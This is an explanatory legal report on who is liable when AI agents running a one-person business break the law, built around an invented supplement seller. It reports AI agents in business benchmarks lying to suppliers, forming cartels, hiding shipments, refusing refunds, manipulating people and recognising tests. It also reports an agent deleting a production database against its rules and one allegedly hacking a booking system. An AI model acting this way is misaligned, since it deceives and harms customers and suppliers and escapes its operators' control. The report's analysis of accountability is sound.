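# Legal liability when a one-person business run by AI agents breaks the law

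## What a one-person agent business is and who stands behind it

A one-person agent business is a firm with a single owner and no staff, in which AI agents do the work that employees would otherwise do. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions towards a goal, such as sending an email or placing a phone call, with little or no human approval of each step. The owner chooses the product and sets the targets, while the agents write the advertisements, answer customers, pursue sales and handle the data.

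An AI agent is not a legal person in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom, so it cannot own money, owe a debt or appear in court. When an agent's email or phone call breaks the law, a human or company has to answer for it, and usually more than one could be liable.

Lawmakers have not settled what an agent is. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed papers, found only one official framework written specifically for agents, which Singapore released in January 2026. The framework's drafters admit that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent". The lack of a definition often doesn't matter for a small online business, because most of the rules it can break concern what happened to a customer and apply whether a person, a script or an agent did it.

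### The firm and the parties around it

People without technical training can now launch businesses on Polsia, a platform where AI agents then run them. In the Mixergy interview *This AI generates $689K*, Polsia's founder, Ben Cera, said that an engineering agent has a web server, a code repository and a database, while a marketing agent has a Twitter account, a Meta advertising account and an email address for contacting strangers. In another Mixergy interview, *Is Polsia a $250M Scam?*, Cera said revenue was running at $10 million a year. The interviewer, Andrew Warner, wrote in a March newsletter about a man whose agents had built 1,682 companies "so far" (Warner, 2026). These numbers come from people with something to promote, and a company that an agent has set up may never sell anything.

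Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, has put them in charge of shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) reported that a lead agent directs sub-agents for buying, customers and logistics. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told the magazine that the agents hire staff and pass labour inspections without a human decision-maker. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that the company opened its platform to outsiders in September. It also cited a reporter who found that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. Among ordinary commercial firms, the telehealth company MEDVi is a near-equivalent.

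At least three parties stand behind any such firm. The *operator* is the person or firm that sets up the agents and runs them for its business; many statutes use the word "deployer". The *model provider* is the company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that makes the underlying AI model available, usually as a paid online service. The *framework developer* writes the software that connects a model to tools, memory and instructions so that it can act. That software is often open source, so volunteers may have written it and the operator may have paid nothing for it.

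The agents reach the outside world through other companies' services, such as review sites, email services, phone carriers, advertising platforms and payment processors. Some firms also use affiliates, independent marketers who earn a commission on each sale they bring in and who may run agents of their own.

In practice the roles overlap. A platform like Polsia supplies the framework and also runs the agents, so its customer may be an operator who has never seen the instructions the agents follow. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds another party, the cloud company that hosts the model, and raises the question of who should pay when a business builds its agent on an open model in another company's cloud.

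### Kinds of liability

Two questions decide most cases, and people often run them together. One is whose act it was. The other is whether carelessness matters.

*Direct liability* is liability for what the law treats as one's own act. A shopkeeper who paints a false claim on her window is directly liable for it. *Vicarious liability* is liability for another's wrongful act because of one's relationship to them. A bakery is vicariously liable when its driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while making deliveries, even if the bakery trained him well. *Secondary liability* is liability for helping or enabling another person's violation. A printer who knowingly makes labels for someone else's counterfeit handbags is secondarily liable.

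The ordinary standard in injury cases is *negligence*, under which the injured person has to show that the defendant took less than reasonable care. *Strict liability* does not depend on intent or carelessness, so someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if the cage was well built. *Product liability* is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product, such as a kettle whose handle snaps, scalding the person pouring. It is strict for some defects and closer to negligence for others. Axios reports that a core dispute is whether companies should be strictly liable for their agents or liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

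Who brings the case matters as much as the kind of liability. A regulator, such as the US Federal Trade Commission or a European data-protection authority, acts for the public. It can seek a fine or an order to stop without identifying anyone who was harmed, and the fine usually goes to the state. A victim sues for their own loss and normally has to prove both the loss and its cause. A false claim that a million people read and ignored is therefore mainly a matter for the regulator. One wrong answer that puts a customer in hospital can lead to large damages even if no regulator takes an interest. Some statutes let a person who received an unlawful call sue for a fixed sum without proving loss.

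An operator and a model provider can agree by contract which of them bears a cost, but such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to lawyers at the firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarised.

### How agents come to break the law

Some owners order the illegal act themselves. An owner who tells an agent to write fifty fake five-star reviews has used it much as he would use a typewriter, and the agent's involvement makes little difference to the legal question.

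Cases are harder when the owner asks only for a result and the agent finds an unlawful way to get it. Axios reports that an Australian asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class.

An agent can also break the law by mistake, when the model behind it produces a wrong date, price or piece of medical advice. From the outside, a mistake looks the same as a deliberate falsehood. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model had at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. A researcher can apply that test with complete logs of the run, which a customer with a single email doesn't have.

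Finally, outsiders can talk an agent into actions that harm the business or its customers. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a shop agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. That shop lost its own goods, but a support agent with the same weakness could give a stranger another customer's records.

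### Tests of agents running a business

The best evidence about agents using unlawful means comes from experiments that give an agent a business and a profit target. The early problems were mostly error and gullibility. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It had a notes tool, web search and a chat channel to customers. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, said it owned a business that would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers but lost money, let staff goad it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and for a while claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded, "we would not hire Claudius". The shop later turned a profit with newer models and new sites in New York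 and London, though The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the agent and that it still made legal errors.

The 2026 tests look different. Several of the newer models run the business competently and deceive people while doing it.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a vending machine business that a model runs for a year, starting with $500 and one machine. The model finds wholesalers by web search, orders by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends if it goes more than ten days in a row without paying. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers write in for refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The instructions make the final bank balance the sole measure of success, which is roughly what an owner in a hurry would tell an agent. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines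 at the same location.

Andon Labs published its latest detailed results in September 2026, which cover six solo runs for each new model. The table's account of Claude Opus 5 also draws on TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Average balance after one simulated year | Conduct on record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to pull |
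| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, ignored complaints that called for refunds, proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Opus 5.5 once gave a new supplier false figures for what its old distributor had charged, calculated by multiplying the real prices by about 0.79. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, so the practice would continue from one simulated day to the next.

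In an earlier round, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none and GPT-5.5 paid all. A real shop that kept the money for faulty goods would be breaking consumer law in Britain and the EU.

GPT-6 Astra, the model that earned the most, never lied, so deception was not necessary for profit. But a simulated year with Astra cost $810 in fees to the model provider, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which lied and earned 93% as much. A small owner choosing on cost alone would pick Sol.

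These are simulations, and TechRepublic rightly cautions that Opus 5 might behave differently in a live system. The models may also know they are being tested. In November the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked twelfth, recognised Vending-Bench as a test, recalled the paper describing it and took customer complaints for exam questions. A model that believes its customers are simulated might treat them worse or better than real ones, and its score doesn't show which.

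A test by the evaluation firm Vals AI bears more directly on privacy law. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how six models, acting as personal assistants, pursued a refund after the 28-day claim deadline, when they could not get it by ordinary means. Grok 4.7 sent 50 messages to the office of some members of parliament, and Gemini lied to a bank. One assistant told five companies about an illness in the family to gain leverage.

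Tests with real money and real customers came last. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on December 5, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, including a same-day printing service for funeral programmes. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The rules banned contacting strangers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. After 77 hours, the fifteen businesses had made 12 sales and lost a total of $2,742, not counting computing costs.

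The agents behaved better than in the simulations, but not perfectly. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, filed 21 requests for human help and sold nothing. The explicit rules may explain some of the improvement, but the evidence is weak because the test lasted three days, produced a dozen sales and used different models from the simulations. An owner who doesn't write such rules cannot count on the same restraint.

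### The example firm

Dana and her business are invented. She owns a US single-member company, which the law treats as separate from her. It sells a sleep supplement online to customers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Dana has no employees. She set up five agents on a free open-source framework, and all of them call a commercial model through the provider's paid service. She told them to double sales within a quarter but gave no instructions about how.

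In one month, without asking her, the agents do the following:

- The marketing agent posts 40 customer reviews that no customer wrote.
- The email agent sends 10,000 marketing emails with no working way to opt out.
- The sales agent places 200 calls in a synthetic voice to people who never agreed to receive them.
- The data agent sends 3,000 customers' answers to a health questionnaire to an advertising platform.
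- The support agent tells a customer that a triple dose is safe. The customer takes it and ends up in hospital.

Dana ordered none of this, and no outsider tricked the agents. With the reviews, the calls and the health data, the agents pursued a sales target by unlawful means, while the advice about the dose was an error. The emails could be either. The agent may have dropped the opt-out to keep the mailing list large, or it may have written a broken link. The only way to tell would be to check its logs, if Dana kept them. The customer in hospital knows that something went wrong, but the 3,000 people whose health answers went to the advertising platform probably don't.

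## Whether the agents' acts count as the operator's own

Dana's agents did five unlawful things, none of which she ordered. A regulator or an injured customer who pursues her company therefore has to show that the acts were the company's own, or at least that the company is liable for them. The simplest way is to treat the agent as a tool, so that its acts are the company's acts. Another is to treat it like an employee and hold the company liable for its wrongs as an employer would be. Some legislatures have also barred companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted by itself.

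The company is the operator because it owns the accounts and sells the supplement. Whether Dana must also pay out of her own pocket depends partly on what she knew.

### The agent as a tool

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

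On this view, the 40 fake reviews are the company's own, as are the emails sent from its address, the calls made over its phone account, and the transfer of health answers from its database to its advertising account. The question hardly arises in the EU for acts like these, because consumer and data-protection rules place duties directly on the trader and on the firm that decides how to use personal data.

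In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, applied the tool view to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare after flying, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page stating that the fare was not available after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

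In the best-known example of a company blaming its AI, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Journalists later attributed Rivers's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, and California legislators repeated one such report in their papers.

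Rivers found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and the airline barely defended itself. An employee represented it, and it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, Rivers had to find both that the chatbot's words were the airline's and that the airline had not taken reasonable care over their accuracy. A company that had tested its chatbot and kept the results might have had a better defense on the second point.

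The same two steps would apply to the hospitalized customer's claim against Dana's company. The advice to take a triple dose counts as the company's own, and the customer must then show that the company was careless. That should not be hard, since Dana gave her agents a sales target and no instructions about how to reach it. The company could reply that the label on the bottle gave the right dose. A court might reduce the damages because the customer had the label in hand, whereas Moffatt would have had to click to reach the contrary web page.

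English lawyers reach much the same result in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement about unintended harm published on July 7, 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and the senior civil judge in England and Wales, chaired the taskforce at the time (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind any court. But Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that the drafters consulted, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that judges have cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

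The drafters expect contracts to settle most disputes and negligence to govern the rest. According to A&O Shearman's detailed summary, *AI liability*, they think a court would probably treat a chatbot's statement as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. This is less likely if a clear notice says that the text comes from an AI and that nobody has reviewed it. Such a notice would give Dana's company little protection in the UK, where a trader cannot use a notice to avoid liability to a consumer for injury caused by the trader's negligence.

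Negligence also requires that the harm was foreseeable. According to Whittaker, someone who uses AI carelessly will probably be liable for foreseeable harm. The software's unpredictability could help Dana if a court asks whether she should have foreseen this particular wrong answer about this particular pill, which she could not have done. But the court could instead ask whether an owner should foresee that an unsupervised support agent will sometimes give customers wrong and dangerous answers, and in late 2026 the answer is clearly yes. The fake reviews would be just as hard to call a surprise, because in published tests agents with a profit target lied to suppliers and withheld refunds.

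Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also sees AI as a tool. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He added that when AI companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, the audit trails (stored records of its instructions and actions) later showed it doing what people had told it to do.

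Brinsa rightly notes that none of this is law. Ferguson's example also leaves out the case that matters most for Dana, who told her agents to double sales but never told them to invent reviews. An incident at PocketOS, a small car-rental software company, is closer to her case. In April 2026 a coding agent there ran into a login problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and backups. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but it used only access that people had left available to it. Dana likewise gave her agents the phone line, the customer database and the right to post without approval. Giving them that access is a better ground for holding her company responsible than the idea that the agents obeyed her.

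### The agent as an employee

Vicarious liability covers only what an employee does within the scope of employment, roughly the work the employer assigned and whatever the employee does to carry it out. Courts hold the employer liable for a detour, a small departure from the job, but not for a frolic, in which the employee goes off on business of their own.

An act can still be part of an employee's job even if the employer forbade it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, although the company had ordered its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay, because the driver was trying to win passengers for it.

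If agents were employees, Dana's company would be liable for all five acts. The marketing, sales, email and data agents were doing their assigned work to meet her target, and the support agent was answering a customer. Neither a written ban on fake reviews nor careful training would have protected the company from liability.

This doctrine requires two persons. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that software makes no such agreement and that no court can punish it. In their example, a human agent with a $100 limit spends $150 on postage and owes the principal the extra $50. A software agent has no money, so the loss stays with whoever deployed it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the taskforce's position that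 nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a person. A company that supplies AI is a person, so a US court could let job applicants argue in *Mobley v. Workday* that a software vendor was the employers' agent.

If a human support worker carelessly tells a customer to take a triple dose of a medicine, the customer has to prove that the worker was careless, and then the employer pays, however well it chose and trained the worker. If software gives the same advice, the customer has to prove that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the software. A careful firm could therefore replace its support staff with agents, give the same bad advice and owe nothing in negligence.

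English law closes part of this gap through non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge by handing the task to someone else. A&O Shearman gives the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that uses another company's diagnostic AI. The trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if the trust took every reasonable precaution, and it would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Courts have found such duties mainly in relationships like the one between hospital and patient, so a supplement seller probably owes none. The gap makes no difference to Dana, who took no precautions, but it could matter a good deal to a more careful competitor and its customers.

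### Laws that bar the defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from pleading "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, so it covers all five of Dana's agents.

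California's AB 316 bars only the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully, and described the bill as a way to rule it out in advance. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators then amended it on September 2, 2025 to clarify which evidence remains available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis. The final bill still lets a defendant raise any other defence, bring evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

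If the customer in hospital sued in California, then, Dana's company could not argue that the support agent acted on its own. It could still argue that another medicine caused the illness, that the model provider deserves part of the blame, or that nobody could have foreseen the answer. The last of these is a milder form of the forbidden argument. A lawyer who says "the system behaved in a way no reasonable operator could have predicted" is offering evidence about foreseeability, which the statute allows, but is also saying that the AI did it. The statute does not define the line between the two, so judges will have to.

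Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 fits the fake reviews better. A business accused of breaking the consumer laws that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement or did the unlawful act. The state can bring such a case without an injured plaintiff. Idaho and Utah have also passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency*. Those laws rule out the theory that Rivers attributed to Air Canada.

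Even without statutes like these, the defence is unlikely to succeed. In *AI liability enters the real world*, Penningtons Manches Cooper interprets the taskforce's statement to mean that "the AI did it" is unlikely to persuade an English court.

### The independent-contractor objection

A better argument for operators starts from the rule that someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't vicariously liable for the contractor's wrongs. A homeowner who hires a roofing firm to fix a leak, for example, isn't normally liable if the roofer carelessly drops a tile on a neighbour. The usual test is whether the hirer can direct how the work is done, as an employer can, or specifies only the result.

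Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that the user of an AI agent often resembles a client, because the user sets a goal and the agent selects the steps. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman never approved the sum and paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would not automatically hold such a user liable for the agent's methods, and would instead place liability on "the developer or deployer who constructed the agent's unconstrained capability space", meaning whoever let the agent make commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

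Yao compares an agent that substitutes its own aim for the user's to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving the employer's business to pursue one's own. In that case, Yao argues, the user is not liable, and the developer bears strict product liability for a design that allowed the change.

To sort the cases, Yao would have a court look in the agent's logs for four things:

- a goal that a human set
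- a chain of ordinary steps from that goal to the harmful act
- whether the act fell within the permissions the agent had
- whether the act carried a high risk, for instance to outsiders, and went ahead without confirmation

All four factors are present in Dana's fake reviews. She set the goal of doubling sales, reviews are an ordinary means to it, the agent had permission to post, and nobody confirmed the posts. The same analysis applies to the other acts meant to increase sales, and the support agent was doing its assigned job, though badly. None of these acts is a frolic, so Yao's contractor analogy applies.

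Yao's scheme does not help Dana. It relieves a user of liability because somebody else, the developer or the deployer, gave the agent its freedom. Dana's company is both the user and the deployer, since it chose the framework, wrote the instructions, supplied the accounts and left out any approval step. Under the scheme, the company would escape liability as the user but still be liable as the deployer.

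Yao reaches a similar conclusion about the case closest to the owner's business. In February 2026 a software maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, respond to activity on GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and write blog posts, and had not read the attack before it appeared. Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave and whether the operator ignored warning signs. The developer might still bear the main responsibility if the software let an agent publish such claims without review.

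The contractor analogy also has weaknesses. A contractor runs a separate business with its own name, tools and usually insurance, and the injured person can sue it. Dana's agents work under her company's name, through its accounts, and own nothing. The control test depends on the *right* to control the work, whether or not anyone uses it. Dana could have read every message before it went out, rewritten the instructions or switched the agents off, which a client cannot do with a roofing firm.

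The objection is stronger where the user and the deployer are different people, as they can be on Polsia. A Polsia customer who has never seen the agents' instructions looks much more like Heyneman, and has a fair argument that the platform should bear most of the loss. There is some English support for shifting liability towards developers as agents become more independent, since Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce thinks greater autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also cautions that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at high levels of autonomy unless tort law develops further. Yao concedes that nobody has yet tested the theory against decided cases and that it works mainly within US law.

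### What the logs would have to show

Yao's test depends on logs, Ferguson relies on them to expose false stories about runaway systems, and a company will need them to prove it took care. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, concludes that businesses will need records that nobody can alter, showing who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the system enforced. He calls this a de facto federal standard, which goes further than anything Ferguson announced. No FTC rule requires such logs.

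The record needs to include more than a transcript of what the agent wrote. Yao's list includes the prompts, each use of an outside tool, approvals, the permissions in force at the time, and the state of the system. Permissions belong on the list because they can differ from the written rules, as they did at PocketOS, where the access token allowed something the rules forbade. Which of these records matter for Dana's firm depends on the act.

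| What the agent did | What the log would need to show |
|---|---|
| Posted 40 fake reviews | Any rule against inventing reviews, and whether a person saw the posts |
| Sent 10,000 emails with no working opt-out | The email template before and after the agent changed it, and any test of the link |
| Placed 200 calls without consent | Where the phone numbers came from, and any check for consent |
| Sent 3,000 customers' health answers to an advertiser | Who connected the two systems, and with what permissions |
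| Advised a triple dose | The customer's exact question, the product information the agent had, and the version of the model |

Proof that the missing opt-out was only a broken link might reduce a penalty, but it would not change whose email it was.

Missing records usually count against whoever should have kept them. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects that an English court could draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep relevant records, or treat the claimant's evidence more favorably. Yao would go further and treat poor logging as evidence that the system was defective.

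Good logs can also hurt the operator. Dana's logs would show an order to double sales within a quarter, with no limits on how. Logs help an operator who set limits and enforced them, for instance by blocking the support agent from discussing doses. Even then, a court may wonder whether a one-person business edited its own records, so the operator should copy each entry to an outside service as it is made, using an account that cannot change the copies. The copies will contain customers' health answers, so data-protection law applies to them too.

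### Offences that require intent

Most consumer-protection rules apply regardless of what the seller intended, so treating the agents as the operator's tools is enough for those rules, but it fails for offences that depend on a state of mind.

In the week after Ferguson spoke, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on attacks by AI agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm agreed that agents' actions are not independent of the people who create them, but warned that hacking law is badly suited to holding those people liable. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, a person must "intentionally access" a computer. The Australian whose agent allegedly broke into a gym's booking system wanted a place in a class. If he didn't ask for the break-in or know about it, a prosecutor would struggle to show that he intended it,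 even though the agent's method was deliberate in the ordinary sense.

AB 316 would make no difference, because it removes a defence, whereas intent is part of what the prosecutor has to prove. It is also a California civil statute, so it cannot change the definition of a federal crime.

This problem is smaller with human staff. American courts have held since 1909 that a corporation can be guilty of a crime through its employees, and they treat an employee's intent as the company's. A prosecutor might find a plan to defraud among any of a firm's fifty salespeople, but can look only to Dana at her company, because AI agents do the work of employees whose intent the law could have attributed to the firm.

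English law on deceit is a little more flexible. A&O Shearman explains that a claimant must show that a human knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and intended people to act on it. No one needs to have read the particular message if a human was sufficiently involved in setting the AI's aims and limits or in deploying it. Dana's instruction to double sales probably isn't enough on its own. If she had seen the invented reviews and left them up, or had told the agents to do whatever it took, a court could find her reckless.

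Because an AI system has no mental state for a court to assess, Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework they call Operational Agency. Courts would look at three observable features of the system, using how strongly it pursues goals in place of intent, how well it predicts consequences in place of foresight, and its safety design in place of reasonable care. The court would then draw a graph of the people and AI systems involved, including developers, operators and users, and use it to trace responsibility back to the humans. The AI would remain property and could not be a defendant.

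Judging the operator by evidence about the AI system would work reasonably well for negligence, where the court asks what a sensible operator would have done and the system's safety design is good evidence. It is much harder to defend in a criminal case. If the marketing agent's log contains a plan to write fake reviews because they raise sales, that is strong evidence that the agent pursued the goal by deception, but little evidence about the operator, Dana, who never read the plan. Convicting her on it would punish her for an intention that no human had, and she could reasonably object that her real fault was carelessness. Legislatures can make careless use of an agent an offence, which would be a more honest way to close the gap than treating the agent's plan as her intent.

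### Agents from several firms

All of Dana's agents belong to her company, run on one framework and call one model. Suppose instead that her marketing agent goes online, finds a "reputation management" agent that another company built and runs, and pays it to improve the product's ratings. That agent buys 40 reviews from a third company's writing agent. Dana has never heard of either company.

Srinivasan argues in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that current law assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer and a human who authorised it to act. In a chain of agents, the first selects the others while it is working, so no human chose the combination. She finds that this causes difficulty under several doctrines. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the acts, and the authorisation ends at the first handoff between companies. AB 316 prevents a defendant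 from blaming its AI, but it does not settle which company is liable when three companies' systems combine to cause a harm. Courts can also divide liability among several wrongdoers, but only with evidence of what each contributed, and most systems do not record what passes between agents.

The contractor exception is a strong defence here, because the reputation service is a separate business with its own methods, and a client is not usually liable for those. Dana's company could say that it bought a marketing service and did not know how the seller worked. The doctrine of implied authority partly counters this defence, because it covers whatever an agent reasonably understands it must do to carry out its task. Hiring a marketing service is a natural step towards doubling sales, so the purchase would probably bind the company. The company would probably not be liable for the fake reviews,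 though, unless the marketing agent asked for them or the price and promises made it obvious what the company was buying. Only the messages between the agents could show that, and two of the three companies have no reason to keep them.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a standard form of identity for agents and a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also suggests that the law could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility, unless the developer proves otherwise. In Dana's case, a court applying that presumption would still have to decide who the developer was, because volunteers wrote the framework and Dana added the instructions and sales target that turned it into a marketing agent.

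## Advertising and consumer-protection violations

Since the agents' acts count as the company's own and most advertising rules don't depend on intent, what the seller knew mainly affects how much it has to pay. Such rules cover the fake reviews, the emails, the calls and the advice about the dose, and Dana's company may have broken them in the United States, the EU and the UK in the same month.

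### Fake reviews and false claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to show that the seller intended to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. Section 12 separately bans false advertising for food, drugs and a few other goods, so it covers ads for a sleep supplement.

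Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, and its power to collect money is limited. A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time owes no civil penalty. The FTC gets an order against the company, which owes penalties if it disobeys. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of recovering customers' money in federal court. The FTC can still recover that money for breaches of its specific rules. For other deception, it must first win an administrative case and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

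An FTC rule on fake reviews took effect on October 21, 2024. It bans a business from writing or creating a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, has used the product or had the experience described. This ban applies whether or not the business knew the review was fake, so the 40 reviews violated it even though Dana never saw them. A business that buys reviews breaks the rule only if it knew or should have known that they were fake, so the FTC would also have had to prove this if Dana's marketing agent had bought the reviews from an outside reputation service.

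A civil penalty is harder for the FTC to obtain than a finding that the company broke the rule. The FTC must show that the company actually knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited by the rule, or that "objective circumstances" fairly imply that it knew. As with criminal intent, Dana's company has no employee whose knowledge would count as its own, so the FTC would have to argue that an owner who gives an agent a sales target and lets it post unsupervised should know that the posts may be deceptive. That argument is plausible, but courts developed the test for human sellers, and it is unclear how it applies to an owner who never checked the posts. A warning from a review site would make Dana's position much worse.

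The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, which the FTC set in January 2025. Some sources still give older figures, such as the $43,792 in Moneywise.

### Marketing emails

CAN-SPAM, the federal law on commercial email, allows a company to email people without their consent if the sender details and subject line are honest and the email includes a valid postal address, a clear notice that it is an advertisement, and a way to opt out. The opt-out must work for at least 30 days after the email is sent, and the company must act on a request within ten business days.

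Dana's 10,000 emails had no working opt-out, and the FTC does not need to prove that anyone intended this. The cause still matters a little, because the statute excuses an opt-out that unexpectedly and temporarily stops working due to a technical problem beyond the sender's control, if the sender fixes it within a reasonable time. This exception doesn't apply if the agent removed the link to keep the mailing list large. Dana could try to use it if the agent wrote a broken link, but a mistake in the company's own template is hard to describe as beyond its control.

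People who receive the emails cannot sue under CAN-SPAM. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per email, subject to the same knowledge requirement as for reviews. State attorneys general can seek up to $250 per email, capped at $2 million for most violations, and a court can triple the award if the violation was willful. Internet service providers can also sue, for smaller sums.

### Calls in a synthetic voice

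The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) bans marketing calls in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to people who have not consented in advance. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules require the consent to be in writing. The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are artificial. Since *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), federal trial judges no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the statute, but it would be hard to argue that an AI-generated voice is not artificial.

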